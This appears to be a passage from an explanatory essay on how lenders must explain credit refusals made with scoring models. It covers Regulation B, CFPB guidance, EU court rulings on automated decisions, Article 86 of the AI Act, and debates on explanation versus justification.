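The comments describe two acceptable ways to choose the reasons. The lender can look for the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of people who scored at or just above the pass mark. In the table, these are her years in the job, followed by her income. Or the lender can compare her with all applicants. If their average contributions were 2.3 for income and 0.9 for years in the job, she would be 0.8 below average on income and 0.6 below on years in the job, so income would come first. A lender that gave only one reason could truthfully name either. The model's score isn't based on a comparison with other people, so the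 "principal" reason depends partly on a reference group that the lender picks afterwards.

The CFPB also provides a sample refusal letter for scored applications. It lists reasons why the applicant "did not score well compared with other applicants", including "type of occupation" and "insufficient bank references". A lender can't just tick the closest item on such a form. According to the comments in the Federal Reserve's version of the regulation (reproduced by CustomsMobile), a lender that considers only references from banks and similar institutions must write "insufficient bank references" rather than "insufficient credit references".

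A separate law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, requires a lender that used a credit score in refusing someone to disclose the score and up to four key factors that lowered it, or five in some cases. Under the CFPB comments, this disclosure doesn't satisfy the duty to give specific reasons. The factors that lowered a credit agency's score aren't necessarily the reasons this lender refused this application.

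### Guidance on complex algorithms

In a logistic regression, each factor has its own contribution, so the lender can compare them. A neural network has no such separate contributions, and methods such as LIME only approximate them. ABA Banking Journal's *CFPB to lenders* (2022) reports that the CFPB's Circular 2022-03 bars lenders from using complex algorithms if doing so leaves them unable to give specific and accurate reasons for denying credit. In Circular 2023-03, the CFPB stated that the duty to give such reasons is the same whatever technology a lender uses. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *CFPB calls for increased specificity and accuracy on reasons for credit denials* (2023) criticised the 2023 circular for "overt suspicion" of AI.

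The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other guidance documents. In its Federal Register notice (2025), the agency calls the withdrawal "not necessarily final" but says it won't enforce or rely on the guidance while reviewing it, and is reducing its enforcement generally.

The withdrawal didn't change Regulation B, because the circulars only interpreted it. The CFPB amended the regulation in April 2026, but the changes summarised in its *12 CFR Part 1002* don't concern the duty to give specific reasons. A lender that can't work out why its neural network refused an applicant still can't write a lawful refusal letter, though the CFPB is probably less likely to take action over it than in 2023.

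The CFPB may have since issued newer guidance on complex algorithms. Liput (2026), in *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices*, writes that the agency issued Circular 2026-03 on 5 May 2026. His description closely matches the withdrawn Circular 2022-03, so he may have confused the two, and he runs a company that sells risk-management services. His column alone is weak evidence that the agency has reversed itself.

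### When a probability counts as a decision in the EU

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects. It also entitles people subject to such decisions to meaningful information about the logic involved.

In 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union had to decide whether a credit score can itself be such a decision (case C-634/21). A bank had refused a woman a loan, and she asked SCHUFA, the German credit agency, how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the details as a trade secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that the lenders made the decisions.

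The Court held that producing the probability is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. Otherwise, the agency wouldn't have to tell applicants how it had calculated the score, and the lender generally couldn't tell them because it wouldn't have the information.

Whether calculating a score counts as a decision depends on how the lender uses it. If an agency supplied our applicant's 57% and the lender refuses almost everyone below 80%, then calculating the score was the decision. If loan officers often approve such applicants after reading their files, the calculation probably wasn't the decision.

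A second judgment, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025), concerns what the person can then find out. A mobile phone company refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month because an automated assessment found her credit standing insufficient. The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her personal data to reach the result. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so a complex formula or a detailed description of every step is not sufficient. Telling her how far different data would have led to a different result may be enough. If the company claims that the information contains trade secrets, it must submit the information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests on each side.

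To a statistician, the lender's four weights and intercept fully explain our applicant's score, but the Court's test is whether the applicant herself can understand the explanation. The lender can follow the Court's suggestion about different data even when nobody can interpret the model, because it can rerun a neural network with a higher income and see how the score changes. It is less certain whether that alone would describe the "principles actually applied" by a very complex model.

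### Article 86 of the AI Act

The GDPR rule on automated decisions may not cover a decision that a person makes with a model's help. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers many of these cases. It applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of certain *high-risk* AI systems, including those that assess people's creditworthiness. If the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person affected considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights, she can ask the organisation for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in the decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The article applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right.

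The AI Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the starting date. Amendments that entered into force in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems of this kind to 2 December 2027. It is less clear whether the delay covers Article 86, which is in a different chapter from those duties but applies only to high-risk systems. An applicant can count on the right only from the later date.

Our refused applicant might receive the following answers. The wording is invented, and each rule leaves the lender some choice.

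| Rule | What the lender could write |
|---|---|
| Regulation B | "Length of employment. Income." |
| GDPR, after *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* | "We estimated your chance of repaying from your income, savings, time in your job and time at your address. With five years in your job, or an income of 52,000, you would have passed." |
| Article 86 | "A scoring system estimated your chance of repaying at 57%. Our loan officer read your file, found nothing to outweigh the score and refused. The main elements were your short time in your job and your income." |

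With five years in the job, her score would be 82%, and with an income of 52,000 it would be just above 80%. The American letter is the shortest and contains no score. Only the GDPR answer shows how far she was from approval.

### The reasons that make a decision right

The applicant cannot learn from any of these letters why it is acceptable to refuse people who have recently changed jobs. Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, argue that this is the kind of answer that matters to her, and that people subject to automated decisions, including decisions about loans, need a right to justification rather than a right to explanation.

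Their argument rests on a distinction from the philosophy of action between a *motivating reason*, which moves someone to act, and a *normative reason*, which makes the act right by some standard. In their example, John suspects that he has a blood-borne disease and donates blood because the donation service will test it. His reason explains the donation but doesn't justify it, since he could have gone to his doctor without putting anyone else at risk.

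Babic and colleagues think methods such as LIME are supposed to provide motivating reasons but don't. LIME fits a simple model that holds only for cases close to one applicant, and it would fit a different model for the next, so they regard the result as a rationalisation. The result isn't a normative reason either, because the fitting procedure doesn't track moral considerations.

They compare their proposal with an appeal in an American court. The appeal judge reviews whether the reasons in the trial judge's written opinion are sound. She doesn't try to discover whether the trial judge had another motive, such as sympathy for the police. Trust without understanding is also common in medicine. Nobody fully understands how paracetamol works, but people have relied on it for decades because they trust the trials and the institutions behind it.

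A confidence score can be a justification in Biran and Cotton's sense, but Babic and colleagues demand much more. They want people to write an ethical defence of how a system's use distributes benefits and harms. In one of their examples, an algorithm ranks 100 patients waiting for a kidney. It places all 50 white patients, who are older and in poor health, ahead of all 50 Black patients, who are young and healthy. A patient called Tom is 57th, and a list of the features that put him there wouldn't make his place acceptable.

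A loan decision can be unfair even when it is probably correct. Suppose people whose parents defaulted on loans default more often themselves. A model that used this fact could be perfectly calibrated, and many people would still object to refusing someone over her parents' debts. The score also leaves out the lender's own choices. Suppose an applicant is more likely than not to repay, but the lender refuses her because it requires an 80% chance of repayment to minimise its losses. To justify the refusal fully, the lender would have to defend that cut-off to her, including why it considered only its own losses when setting it.

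### The case for knowing the actual process

Legal writers often use "justification" in a sense that includes explanation. Wasserman Rozen, Elkin-Koren and Gilad-Bachrach (2023), in *The Case Against Explainability*, define an explanation as an account of the main factors that led to a decision, and a justification as an account that also shows why the decision is right and just. They identify four purposes of giving reasons in law: to make decisions better and more just, to help people challenge them, to respect the autonomy of the people involved, and to strengthen the decision-maker's authority.

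The second purpose is the hardest for a pure right to justification to serve. Suppose our applicant has been in her job for ten years, and someone typed 1 instead of 10. With the correct figure, her logit would be 3.0 and her score 95%. She couldn't discover the mistake from the 57%, or from an excellent moral defence of the lender's policy. The words "length of employment" would probably be enough to make her ask. (A copy of her data would also reveal it, if she thought to check every entry.)

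Babic and colleagues could answer that someone can correct the error without knowing anything about the model. They compare justification to a second look, and anyone who reassessed her case would see the right number of years. But she first needs a reason to ask for that second look, and they would not have organisations routinely justify every decision.

Discrimination is a harder problem for their position. They suggest that a patient's race should perhaps never be a factor in deciding his place in the queue, whatever the consequences. This restricts how the decision is made, so someone has to find out how it was made. They also imagine a transparent and otherwise fair algorithm that reduces patients' chances by a tenth if they drive a red sports car, to show that understanding an algorithm doesn't always make people trust it. The example also shows why understanding is useful, since nobody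 would have found the rule by reading a defence of the queue's general principles. They concede in a footnote that evidence of a bribe would matter on appeal, so motivating reasons are sometimes relevant after all.

Wasserman Rozen and colleagues nevertheless reject explanations as the remedy for people subject to AI decisions. They argue that reasons improve legal decisions mainly because a human decision-maker takes more care when she knows she must give them. A model computes the same output whether or not anyone will ask for reasons. They conclude that machine-generated explanations fail at the first three purposes and excel only at the fourth, which is dangerous because an explanation that makes a decision easier to accept can also manipulate people. The finding that people trusted a food recommender about as much with empty explanations as with real ones supports this worry.

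Their argument applies less well to lenders than to models. A lender's staff choose the features, the model and the cut-off, and a duty to state the actual reasons can affect all three choices. If the staff would be embarrassed to give "age of automobile" as a reason in thousands of letters, they can remove that feature.

### What testing can do instead

The lender can do much of the checking without looking inside the model. It can validate its scores against repayments, submit the same application with a different postcode, or compare how often it refuses people from different groups, which is called outcome testing. An applicant whose refusal letter gives "postcode" as the reason can't tell whether postcodes stand in for race, but comparing thousands of decisions may show it.

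Babic and colleagues illustrate both the strength and the limit of such tests. During a flu outbreak, a hospital decides to treat the sickest patients first and then finds that it refuses Black patients four times as often as white ones. This disparity would not undermine the policy if white patients were sicker, but it would if the hospital's measure failed to detect illness in Black patients. The figures are a good reason to investigate, but someone has to examine how the measure works to find out which explanation is right.

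Tests also reveal only the problems someone thinks to look for. Nobody would notice the penalty for red sports cars until they sorted the patients by car. Lenders also can't check their scores for refused applicants such as ours, because they have no repayments to compare them with.

Outcome testing has lost some of its legal force in the United States. Regulation B used to recognise an "effects test", under which a neutral-looking practice could count as discrimination because of its unequal effects. The CFPB removed the test in its April 2026 amendments. According to National Law Review's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026), neutral criteria now violate the Equal Credit Opportunity Act only if they serve as proxies for protected characteristics and someone designed or applied them intending to advantage or disadvantage people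 on that basis. The staff's reasons for designing or applying the criteria therefore become decisive, rather than the reasons for the model's prediction. The rule may not cover a lender whose network learned to use postcodes as a proxy for race without anyone intending it.

Mondaq's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026), which welcomes the rule, notes that claims based on unequal effects remain possible for home loans under the Fair Housing Act, and that state laws are unaffected. The rule will most affect products such as credit cards and personal loans. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) reports that the rule took effect on 21 July 2026 and that two organisations challenged it in a federal court in Massachusetts on 29 October. Rouzer wrote the report for the National Consumer Law Center, which represents both organisations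 jointly with the Legal Defense Fund.
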